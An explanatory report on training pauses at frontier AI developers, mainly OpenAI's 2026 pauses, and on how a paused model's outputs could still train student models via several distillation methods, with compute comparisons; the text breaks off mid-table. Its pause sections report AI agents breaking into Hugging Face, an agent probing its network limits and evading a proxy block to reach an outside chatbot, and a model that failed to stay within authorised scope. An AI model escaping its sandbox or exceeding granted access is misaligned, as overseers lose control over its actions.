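# Training new AI models on the outputs of a paused frontier model

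## What a training pause stops and what it leaves running

A training pause is a decision by an AI developer to stop training one or more of its models for a time, usually until it has dealt with a safety problem. The paused model stops changing, but the developer can in most cases still run it and can use its outputs to train other models. Developers were routinely training models this way, a practice known as distillation, years before the first pauses.

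A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a paused model is a frontier model whose developer has stopped its further training or its release but kept a copy. A pause is meant to gain time, and training new models on the paused model's outputs could reduce the time gained. Suppose a developer stops training its best model because the model has become dangerously good at breaking into computers, then uses that model's answers to bring a second model close to the same level. The pause has held back the first model but has not kept the dangerous skill out of the second. Outsiders who can still query the paused model may be able to do something similar. How well this works, and whether a rule about pauses should cover it, depend on how developers make models and what exactly they stop when they announce a pause.

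### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, and large models have many billions of them. Training changes the weights. Between training runs, the weights are stored in files that the developer can copy, and a pause leaves those files unchanged.

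In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and code. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting base model continues text fluently and has absorbed a lot of information, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

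Post-training is everything after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer gives the model worked examples, such as questions with good answers, and adjusts its weights by much the same next-token method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. RL has become central to training agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent has to act before anyone can grade it, so a model can try to escape its test environment during RL.

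Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights. The model produces a token, the software adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If the model has tools, some of its outputs are commands that other software carries out, and the results are returned to the model as text. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to generate every attempt before the grader can score it.

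Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. A common estimate for a standard language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token, because it skips the step that works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Generating a billion tokens with it takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 30,000 times less. Some rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold.

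Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher only runs inference, supplying probabilities, written text or grades, and only the student's weights change.

### Three kinds of pause

Developers and journalists use "pause" for at least three different measures, and whether a model can keep producing training data depends on which one is in force.

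The mildest kind of pause stops training but keeps the model in service. Customers and staff continue to send it prompts, and someone could train a student model on any of its answers. The developer can also record the model's probabilities because it holds the weights, while outsiders usually get only the text. Neither would have much difficulty collecting a large amount of text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post for two models it released in November 2026, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the more expensive one. At that price, a billion output tokens would cost a customer $40,000, plus the cost of the prompts.

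Under a release hold, the developer keeps the model off the market but continues to use it internally. Outsiders cannot query it, but it can still produce as much output as before, and the hold alone does not require training to stop. A release hold is also the hardest measure to observe from outside, since there are no customers to notice what the model can do or how much it is running.

Only an inference stop ends the production of new outputs. Even then, the developer still has the model's earlier outputs, including conversation logs, test transcripts and graded attempts from RL, and could train a student on them without running the teacher again. A complete inference stop would also seriously hamper safety work, because nobody can test a model, or find out why it misbehaved, without running it. Developers therefore have good reason to stop only some inference, and whether the model can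 still serve as a teacher then depends on which uses they allow.

### August 2026: a pause in reinforcement learning

OpenAI took measures of all three kinds in 2026. In July, agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's immediate response was a narrow inference stop. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it halted frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited route for executing code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one by one. The stop, as described, never covered runs in which a model only wrote text.

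A separate worry was Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that policy had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached this level, to give it time to develop further safeguards.

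On August 18, OpenAI reported a "pause in reinforcement learning (RL) training on our latest models intended for deployment", which had lasted two weeks. Its largest planned frontier RL run remained on hold until August 28, according to the company's later post *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued "smaller-scale training and evaluations", which it said were meant to assess how models behaved, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment (that a model acts as its makers intend). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described this as a pause in frontier training efforts. Fortune wrote, more precisely, that OpenAI had for the first time paused "aspects of AI development" over safety.

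OpenAI's phrase is narrow. It covers only RL, so it excludes pretraining. It also excludes fine-tuning on worked examples, a standard way to train a student model on a teacher's text. A model that OpenAI built purely for research would fall outside the phrase too, because it would not be "intended for deployment". Students are usually smaller than their teachers, so training one might well count as smaller-scale training, although a student meant for sale would not fit well with the purposes OpenAI gave.

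Astra itself also kept running. Some of its training and evaluation already met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" waited for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. From August 7, the company required monitoring of all Astra inference with tools, but it mentioned no such requirement for inference without tools. The monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An employee could presumably have Astra write a million worked solutions to mathematics problems without triggering an alarm, since nothing in the announcement forbade it.

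The measures were a response to models that had acted on systems they were supposed to leave alone, and a model that only writes is less of a concern for that problem. Their wording doesn't cover what later happens to the writing, but none of this is evidence that OpenAI trained a student model on Astra's text that August.

### September 2026: "inference with tool-use"

The next pause was broader. On September 20, OpenAI had an agent without internet access look for hard-to-find information. When its searches failed, the agent began testing its network restrictions. After a proxy blocked one direct attempt, it found another way to reach an outside chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task. The automatic shutdown did not trigger, and staff ended the run manually two and a half hours after an alert.

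OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models", according to the statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and carrying out further red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weak points.

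As worded, the pause probably did not cover ordinary text generation. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply only to inference, in which case all training of the top models stopped, but inference stopped only where it involved tools. Or it may also apply to training and evaluation, which would make the pause narrower still. On either reading, a model answering prompts in plain text falls outside the pause, because even tool use "defined broadly" can hardly include using no tools. The pause would not obviously have covered training a smaller student model either, since the student would not be one of the "most capable models".

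OpenAI's wording when it ended the pause suggests a broader stop. On October 1 it restarted "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models", according to the statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Unlike the earlier statement, this one doesn't mention tools. If OpenAI resumed internal inference in general, it may have stopped all of it, including text. It is also possible, and perhaps more likely, that the later phrase loosely summarizes the earlier, more careful one. The word "internal" at least suggests that OpenAI never meant the pause to cover answers to customers.

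OpenAI put the length of the pause at 11 days. Eleven days before October 1 is September 20, the day of the incident, so OpenAI seems to have counted from when it stopped the first run, not from its later decision to stop the others.

Some agents were running during the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), based on the October 23 announcement, reports that OpenAI checked its repairs by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes the continuing tests as work for teams of "our strongest models". If OpenAI also used models of that rank in September, the pause on tool-using inference had an exception for red-teaming. That exception would be sensible,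 but the original sentence did not mention it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. This requirement would not cover fine-tuning a small student model on a paused model's answers, because that is not a frontier RL run.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

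Also on September 28, with training still paused, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale earlier in September. Reuters, relaying the report, said OpenAI shelved the release because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

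In its November post, OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model whose release it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The post also describes three stages, with a safety review before each move. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, the model goes out to people and organisations more broadly. A model that has not reached external deployment can be at either of the earlier stages, and it can write text at both. Which stage GPT-6.1 Astra was at after September, and how much OpenAI ran it, is not public.

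A day after the report, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line of models for everyday work, and the upgrade came at DevDay, its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. RL training resumed two days after the launch, so the pause evidently did not stop OpenAI from releasing a new model.

No public evidence shows that the shelved model was the teacher for its sibling, GPT-6.1 Sol, which went on sale within a day of the shelving. The timing is poor evidence, since a company prepares a conference launch well in advance and models of one generation tend to appear close together. OpenAI is not known to have said publicly how it trained GPT-6.1 Sol, so outsiders have little basis for suspecting distillation or ruling it out.

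The pauses in training were over by December 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and developers in November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both models reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model, has had no known public release, and OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra instead. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is the shelved model after more training, and the origin of Sol is also unclear.

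It is hard to tell from test scores whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Distillation can bring a cheap model that close to an expensive one, but so can better data from other sources or more RL. Telling these apart would require OpenAI's records of what went into the training.

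## How a student model learns from a teacher

A teacher can supply probabilities, finished text, scores on text that the student wrote, or the problems and grades for other kinds of training, and a developer's training records could show any of these. A paused model can still do all of this if someone is still allowed to run it. The methods need different things from the teacher, which largely determines who can use them.

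### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The oldest method uses the numbers a model computes just before it picks a word. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

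Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to reproduce these probabilities. They argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers hold much of what a large model has learned. For example, an image model will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

The same applies to text. Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "He parked the …" and knows only three words:

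| Word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 | Single right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 6 | 95.2% | 69.6% | 100% |
| truck | 3 | 4.7% | 25.6% | 0% |
| carrot | −2 | 0.03% | 4.8% | 0% |

An ordinary training example contains only the last column, in which "truck" and "carrot" are equally wrong. The teacher considers "truck" about 150 times as likely as "carrot", but at T = 1 both probabilities are too small to have much effect on training. Raising the temperature makes the difference between them large enough to matter. If the student starts by giving each word a probability of one third, training on the single right answer pushes "truck" and "carrot" down equally hard, while training on the T = 3 column pushes "carrot" down nearly four times as hard as "truck".

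The training procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. Hinton and colleagues combined two losses:

L = a × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − a) × H(y, q₁), where H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

In the first term, p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at temperature T. In the second, y is the right answer, when it is known, and q₁ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1. The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and the best results generally came from putting most of the weight on the first term. A higher temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student's parameters by a factor of T², so the formula multiplies the term by T² to compensate. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

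In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and it missed the others mainly because it had learned that "3" was almost never the answer. After the researchers corrected that bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s. It had apparently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits. The network was tiny and the task was easy, but the result suggests that leaving a subject out of the examples may not keep the student from learning it.

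The developer runs the teacher and student over the same text and trains the student to reduce the difference between their probabilities at every position. The text can come from anywhere, including books and web pages written by people. The teacher doesn't need to generate any text in that case, so a log of everything a paused model had written would contain no trace of the training. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the two models need a shared vocabulary of tokens, because otherwise there is no simple way to compare their probabilities. Vocabularies are large, so some methods use only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position.

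### Training on the teacher's text

A simpler method needs no probabilities. Kim and Rush introduced it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and trained the student on those translations. The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

L = −Σₙ log q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₙ is the nth token of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given everything before it.

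The teacher's text still contains information about its probabilities. If the teacher in the example above completed "He parked the …" 10,000 times, about 470 completions would be "truck" and about three would be "carrot". Someone with enough samples could therefore recover the table. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, makes the general point that training on sampled text leads to the same objective as training on the full probabilities. Withholding probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

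A student learns much more about solving hard problems when the text includes the teacher's reasoning. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student little about how to solve the next one. A reasoning trace contains the intermediate steps, and the student trains on every token of them. Developers usually start with problems whose answers they can check. The teacher writes a trace and an answer for each problem, the developer discards responses with wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reports that the datasets used for this training typically consist of mathematics or coding problems with validated traces from that model.

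DeepSeek itself used the method to make six students from existing Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, according to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned them for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples, which it also used to train the final R1. Roughly 600,000 of these examples demonstrated reasoning and the rest covered other tasks, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). The reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1 that had been through only the first two stages of its training. A model whose training stops early could evidently still be a useful teacher, even if it is unfinished.

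A student trained on a teacher's text can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Another problem appears when the student writes long answers of its own.

### Scoring the student's own writing

A student that trains on the teacher's text practises continuing passages that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes how an early error can affect all later predictions. If the student makes an error at one token in a thousand, the chance that it has made at least one by the time it has written 2,000 tokens is about 86%. After that, it is continuing a kind of text that its training examples did not contain, so further errors become more likely. Song and Zheng cite an older theoretical result on learning by imitation, in which the total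 error grows, in the worst case, with the square of the length, so doubling the length of an answer could quadruple the total error.

On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it wrote itself. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the way a model chooses what to do next, and training is on-policy when the model's current policy produces the examples. The procedure that Thinking Machines Lab describes has four steps:

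1. The developer sets up the teacher so that it can return probabilities.
2. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the software records the probability that the student gave to each token it chose.
3. The teacher reads the answer and computes its own probability for each of those tokens.
4. The software scores each token by the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. A reinforcement-learning update then makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

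Suppose the student gives "carrot" a probability of 5% after "He parked the …" and writes it. The teacher gives it 0.03%, so the score is about −5.1. If the student had instead written "truck", to which it gave 2% and the teacher gave 4.7%, the score would have been about +0.9.

Averaged over what the student writes, these scores measure how far it is from the teacher. The measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the method tries to make it as small as possible:

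KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

L = E[ Σₙ KL( q(· | cₙ) ‖ p(· | cₙ) ) ]

Here cₙ is the prompt plus the first n − 1 tokens of the answer, and E is an average over prompts and answers that the student generates. The divergence is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities at every position the student reaches.

Forward KL swaps p and q, which changes the result. If a student gives "car" 90% and the other two words 5% each, the forward KL between it and the teacher at T = 1 is about 0.05. This is small because forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, which is very low for "carrot". The reverse KL is about 0.20, nearly all of it from "carrot", because it weights each word by the student's probability. Reverse KL therefore heavily penalizes text the teacher would be unlikely to write. It penalizes a student less than forward KL does for leaving out some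 of the teacher's good alternatives, so the student's answers can become less varied.

Training on the student's own text protects against compounding errors. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher scores the tokens that follow, so training covers situations where the student has to recover. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess with a coach who grades each of your moves. Learning from the teacher's text is more like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing games and finding out only who won.

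In one of the lab's examples, a small student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. The teacher only had to process the student's answer once, which takes much less compute than writing its own solution.

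Training on the student's own text may have only a small advantage in practice. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained students with about 1 billion weights from teachers with 8 billion. They compared text written by the student with text written by the teacher, keeping the rest of the setup fixed. Across medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's, though the student's text helped on arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training. The choice of divergence made a clearer difference. Forward KL gave stable results with either kind of text, while reverse KL was more sensitive and worked better with the student's text. Students that write very long answers or work for hours as agents have more chances to make mistakes than the students in this experiment,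 so the advantage may be larger for them.

The teacher must also be able to judge the student's text, which is unlike its own. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a teacher continues a student's solution less accurately when the student has written more of it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities new to the student.

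On-policy distillation also works with several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which each question goes to a specialist teacher for its subject. A paused model could teach one subject while other models teach the rest, so only part of the student's ability would come from the paused model.

Someone who can obtain only the teacher's text needs another source of scores. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, and trained a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish those answers from the student's. The student then trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the discriminator, which kept training alongside it. The discriminator gives one score for a whole answer, which is less detailed than a score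 for each token, but the students still did better than students fine-tuned on the same teacher's text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses only text, and scores the student's answers against criteria written with the help of the teacher's answers.

### The teacher as grader, rewriter or problem-setter

A teacher can also grade the student's work without giving it anything to imitate. The teacher reads several of the student's attempts at a task and scores each one, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The student then trains on those scores by reinforcement learning, and none of the teacher's writing needs to enter its training data. Each attempt gets only one grade, however long it is, so this feedback is sparser than a score for every token. But the student is free to find solutions that the teacher would not have written, which affects whether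 it can surpass the teacher.

A teacher can rewrite existing documents to make them cleaner or more useful. It might remove advertising from a web page, or turn a textbook chapter into questions with worked answers. The student can train on the results during fine-tuning or during pretraining, in which case the teacher shapes the base model before post-training begins. A teacher can also filter millions of documents, choosing which ones to keep. The student may then train entirely on human-written text that the paused model selected.

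A teacher acting as a problem-setter writes tasks for the student to attempt, perhaps with a program that grades the answers. The teacher provides problems in the student's weak areas that are neither too easy nor impossible. For example, a paused model with dangerous cyber skills could build a series of increasingly difficult computer systems for a student to break into. The student would learn from its own attempts, and the records would contain no demonstrations of an attack by the paused model.

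This kind of work can take up much of a model's output. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, calls synthetic data arguably the most useful day-to-day method AI researchers have for improving models. He says most distillation is fairly benign work that uses many tokens to refine existing data into a few good tokens. To make synthetic data for Olmo 3, Ai2 used millions of hours of processor time on a supercomputer, as well as cloud credits.

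### What people mean by "distillation"

Hinton and colleagues used "distillation" to mean training a small model to match the probabilities of a large one or of a group of models. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year, used the word more broadly, for any transfer of knowledge "from a cumbersome model to a convenient model". Lambert writes that people now commonly use it for any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, though he thinks "synthetic data" would generally be a better description. Helen Toner of Georgetown University draws a similar distinction in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She explains that using distillation to create training data simply means prompting one model to produce text for training another.

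In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert gives an example in which it is hard to say whether a model is distilled from GPT. A developer uses a GPT model to write a first batch of training data for a small, specialised model that turns PDF files into clean text. The small model then converts a huge number of documents, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the result. The GPT model influenced this final model, but the final model trained mainly on the text of the PDFs and may have learned very little that is particular to GPT.

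His larger concern is the phrase "distillation attacks", which Anthropic used for Chinese companies' attempts to extract the abilities of its Claude models. He objects to the jailbreaking, hacking or use of false identities to get access, and he would call that abuse. If "distillation" comes to mean misconduct, he argues, lawmakers may restrict a standard technique that academics and small companies depend on. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines distillation broadly and separates authorised from adversarial uses. That distinction is useful for protecting a company's property, but it doesn't help with a pause, because a developer needs no one else's permission to train a student on its own paused model.

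A pause rule that banned "distillation" without defining it would therefore be unclear in scope. Under the original, narrow meaning, a developer could still fine-tune a student on hundreds of thousands of the paused model's reasoning traces, which is how DeepSeek made its students. Under the loosest meaning, the rule might cover every model trained on a document that the paused model had cleaned up. Many definitions also say that the student is smaller or weaker, but a developer could use the same methods to train a student as large as the paused model. A workable rule needs to use a narrower word, or to state which outputs it covers and what developers may not do with them.

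A broad ban would also affect ordinary products. Toner notes that Google distils its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Lambert quotes Anthropic as saying that frontier developers "routinely distill their own models to create smaller, cheaper versions for their customers". He believes, without giving a source, that Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD* (Fu, Huang and colleagues) cites public reports on three Chinese models or model families, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, as evidence that developers are adopting on-policy distillation or closely related methods.

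Developers also distill other companies' models. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese models with public weights, and that his own Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI.

Lambert also says that frontier developers have internal-only models for generating synthetic data. A developer could easily use a model under a release hold as a teacher in the same way, without inventing a new process. If it agreed not to, it could still distil cheaper products from an older model, but they would probably be worse.

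### Who can get what from the teacher

Anyone who has a model's weights can use all of these methods. That includes the developer and, if the weights are public, everyone who downloads them. Besides the model's text and probabilities, they can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and train a student to match those too. A developer cannot recall public weights, so even if it stops its own training, others can still use the model as a teacher.

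Customers of a closed model mostly get text, but some older models also return token probabilities through the API, the interface through which paying customers' software sends prompts to a model. Lambert's claim that the technical form of distillation is impossible through an API is therefore slightly too strong for those models. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shows a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that does not write reasoning traces. However, those probabilities are for the model's own output, and on-policy distillation needs them for text that the student wrote. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that users could expect from GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

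Reasoning traces are harder for customers to get than final answers. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies typically obscure their models' full reasoning, and that some customers try to extract it with specially designed prompts. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces. Customers can easily get final answers, grades and rewritten documents, although the terms of service generally forbid using these outputs to build a competing model.

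The table assumes that the paused model is still running and, for customers, still on sale.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Developer with the weights | Outside customer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching activations | Numbers inside the model, which require the weights | Yes | No |
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities over the vocabulary at each position | Yes | Usually no; some older models return the top 20 |
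| Fine-tuning on answers | Final text | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | Reasoning traces and final text | Yes | Usually no, unless the customer extracts the traces |
| On-policy distillation | A probability for each token the student wrote | Yes | No, but substitutes exist that need only final text |
| Grading, rewriting and problem-setting | Final text, including grades | Yes | Yes |

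## How much capability passes over, and at what cost in compute

Most experiments on how much a student model learns from its teacher use competition mathematics, because software can check the answers. The usual test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 problems a year for strong school students. A model's score is the percentage of problems it solves in one attempt, usually averaged over several attempts. Each problem is worth about three percentage points, so a difference of one or two points means little.

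### DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning (RL) without a teacher, using the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base model for both. The version fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from the R1 project scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the version trained by RL scored 47.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project as a case study. DeepSeek concluded that distilling a powerful model into a smaller one works very well, and that a small model may not do as well even after large-scale RL.

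Thinking Machines Lab gives scores for two smaller students that trained on the same number of R1 examples, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives the scores of the teacher at different stages:

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Student of R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student of R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Student of R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Same base model, RL instead of a teacher | 32 billion | 47.0% |
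| Intermediate R1 ("Dev2") | 671 billion | 74.0% |
| Final R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% |

Even the smallest student in the table beat the RL-trained model, which had more than four times as many weights. The largest student came within seven or eight points of the final R1. But the reasoning examples apparently came from the version DeepSeek calls Dev2, and the largest student was less than half a problem behind that version on this test. This student had about a twentieth of R1's weights, but it needed nearly as much computation per token because R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each one.

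*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the two largest students also outperformed o1-mini, a small commercial reasoning model from OpenAI, on mathematics and coding.

By a rough estimate, this fine-tuning took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, three passes over them would come to 12 billion tokens. Training 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining R1's own base model, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or some 1,400 times as much.

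The teacher's reinforcement learning (RL) also took a lot of compute. R1-Zero, an earlier model in the project that learned to reason through RL alone, generated 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The students got the benefit of this kind of trial and error by training on 800,000 finished examples.

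DeepSeek's comparison doesn't prove that a small model needs a teacher, because it involved only one RL run with the methods DeepSeek had in January 2025. Better methods might have closed much of the gap. Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models, and reports a score of 97.0% on AIME 2025. That model is much larger than DeepSeek's students, with a trillion weights in total and 35 billion used per token, but the result suggests that distillation is a shortcut to strong reasoning rather than a requirement.

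A project called s1, also from early 2025, got a large improvement from far fewer examples. Its researchers, several of them at Stanford University, collected about 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, then chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these 1,000 examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from about 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave only slightly better results, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave clearly worse ones.

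A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. The Qwen model presumably already knew most of what it needed, and the traces taught it to work through a problem at length and check its steps. If so, the number of examples taken from a paused model is a poor measure of how much a student model has gained from them.

### Cheaper than reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has to find a good strategy for solving a problem before it can reinforce that strategy. Thinking Machines Lab describes the process as a search in which the model keeps trying small variations on strategies it already has. The search is slow because each attempt gets only one grade. Once the search has found a good strategy, a student model can learn it directly from a teacher's token-by-token scores, without learning the intermediate strategies.

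The lab measured the difference in an experiment that resembles the position of a developer with a paused model. It trained a Qwen base model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems by RL, then used on-policy distillation to train a fresh copy of the same base model with the RL-trained model as teacher. The fresh copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 training steps, while RL had needed 70. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and fewer answers per step, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less compute.

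That figure excludes the RL that produced the teacher. The omission would be serious for a developer starting from nothing, but a developer with a paused model has already done that RL. The experiment also favoured distillation because the teacher and student differed only by one round of RL, and the student could already produce anything the teacher wrote, even if rarely. The lab needed much larger batches when the two models had less in common.

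A second experiment had a more ordinary starting point. The lab fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight base model on 400,000 prompts with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared ways of getting from there to about 70%:

| Method | Teacher's compute (FLOP) | Student's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning on teacher-written traces (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
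| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation needed about a ninth as much compute as training on extra teacher traces if those traces already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if the teacher still had to generate them. The lab never ran the training on extra traces, but estimated that the student would need about 2 million prompts in total, assuming that progress continued at the same rate.

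The saving also applies only to the last ten points. Both routes begin with the same 400,000 prompts, which took 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the student and 8.5 × 10²⁰ for the teacher. With that included, on-policy distillation reduces the compute for the whole process by a factor of between three and four and a half, which is still a large saving but smaller than the headline figure.

The lab was partly repeating a result from Qwen's developers, who had compared RL and on-policy distillation from a similar starting point:

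| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
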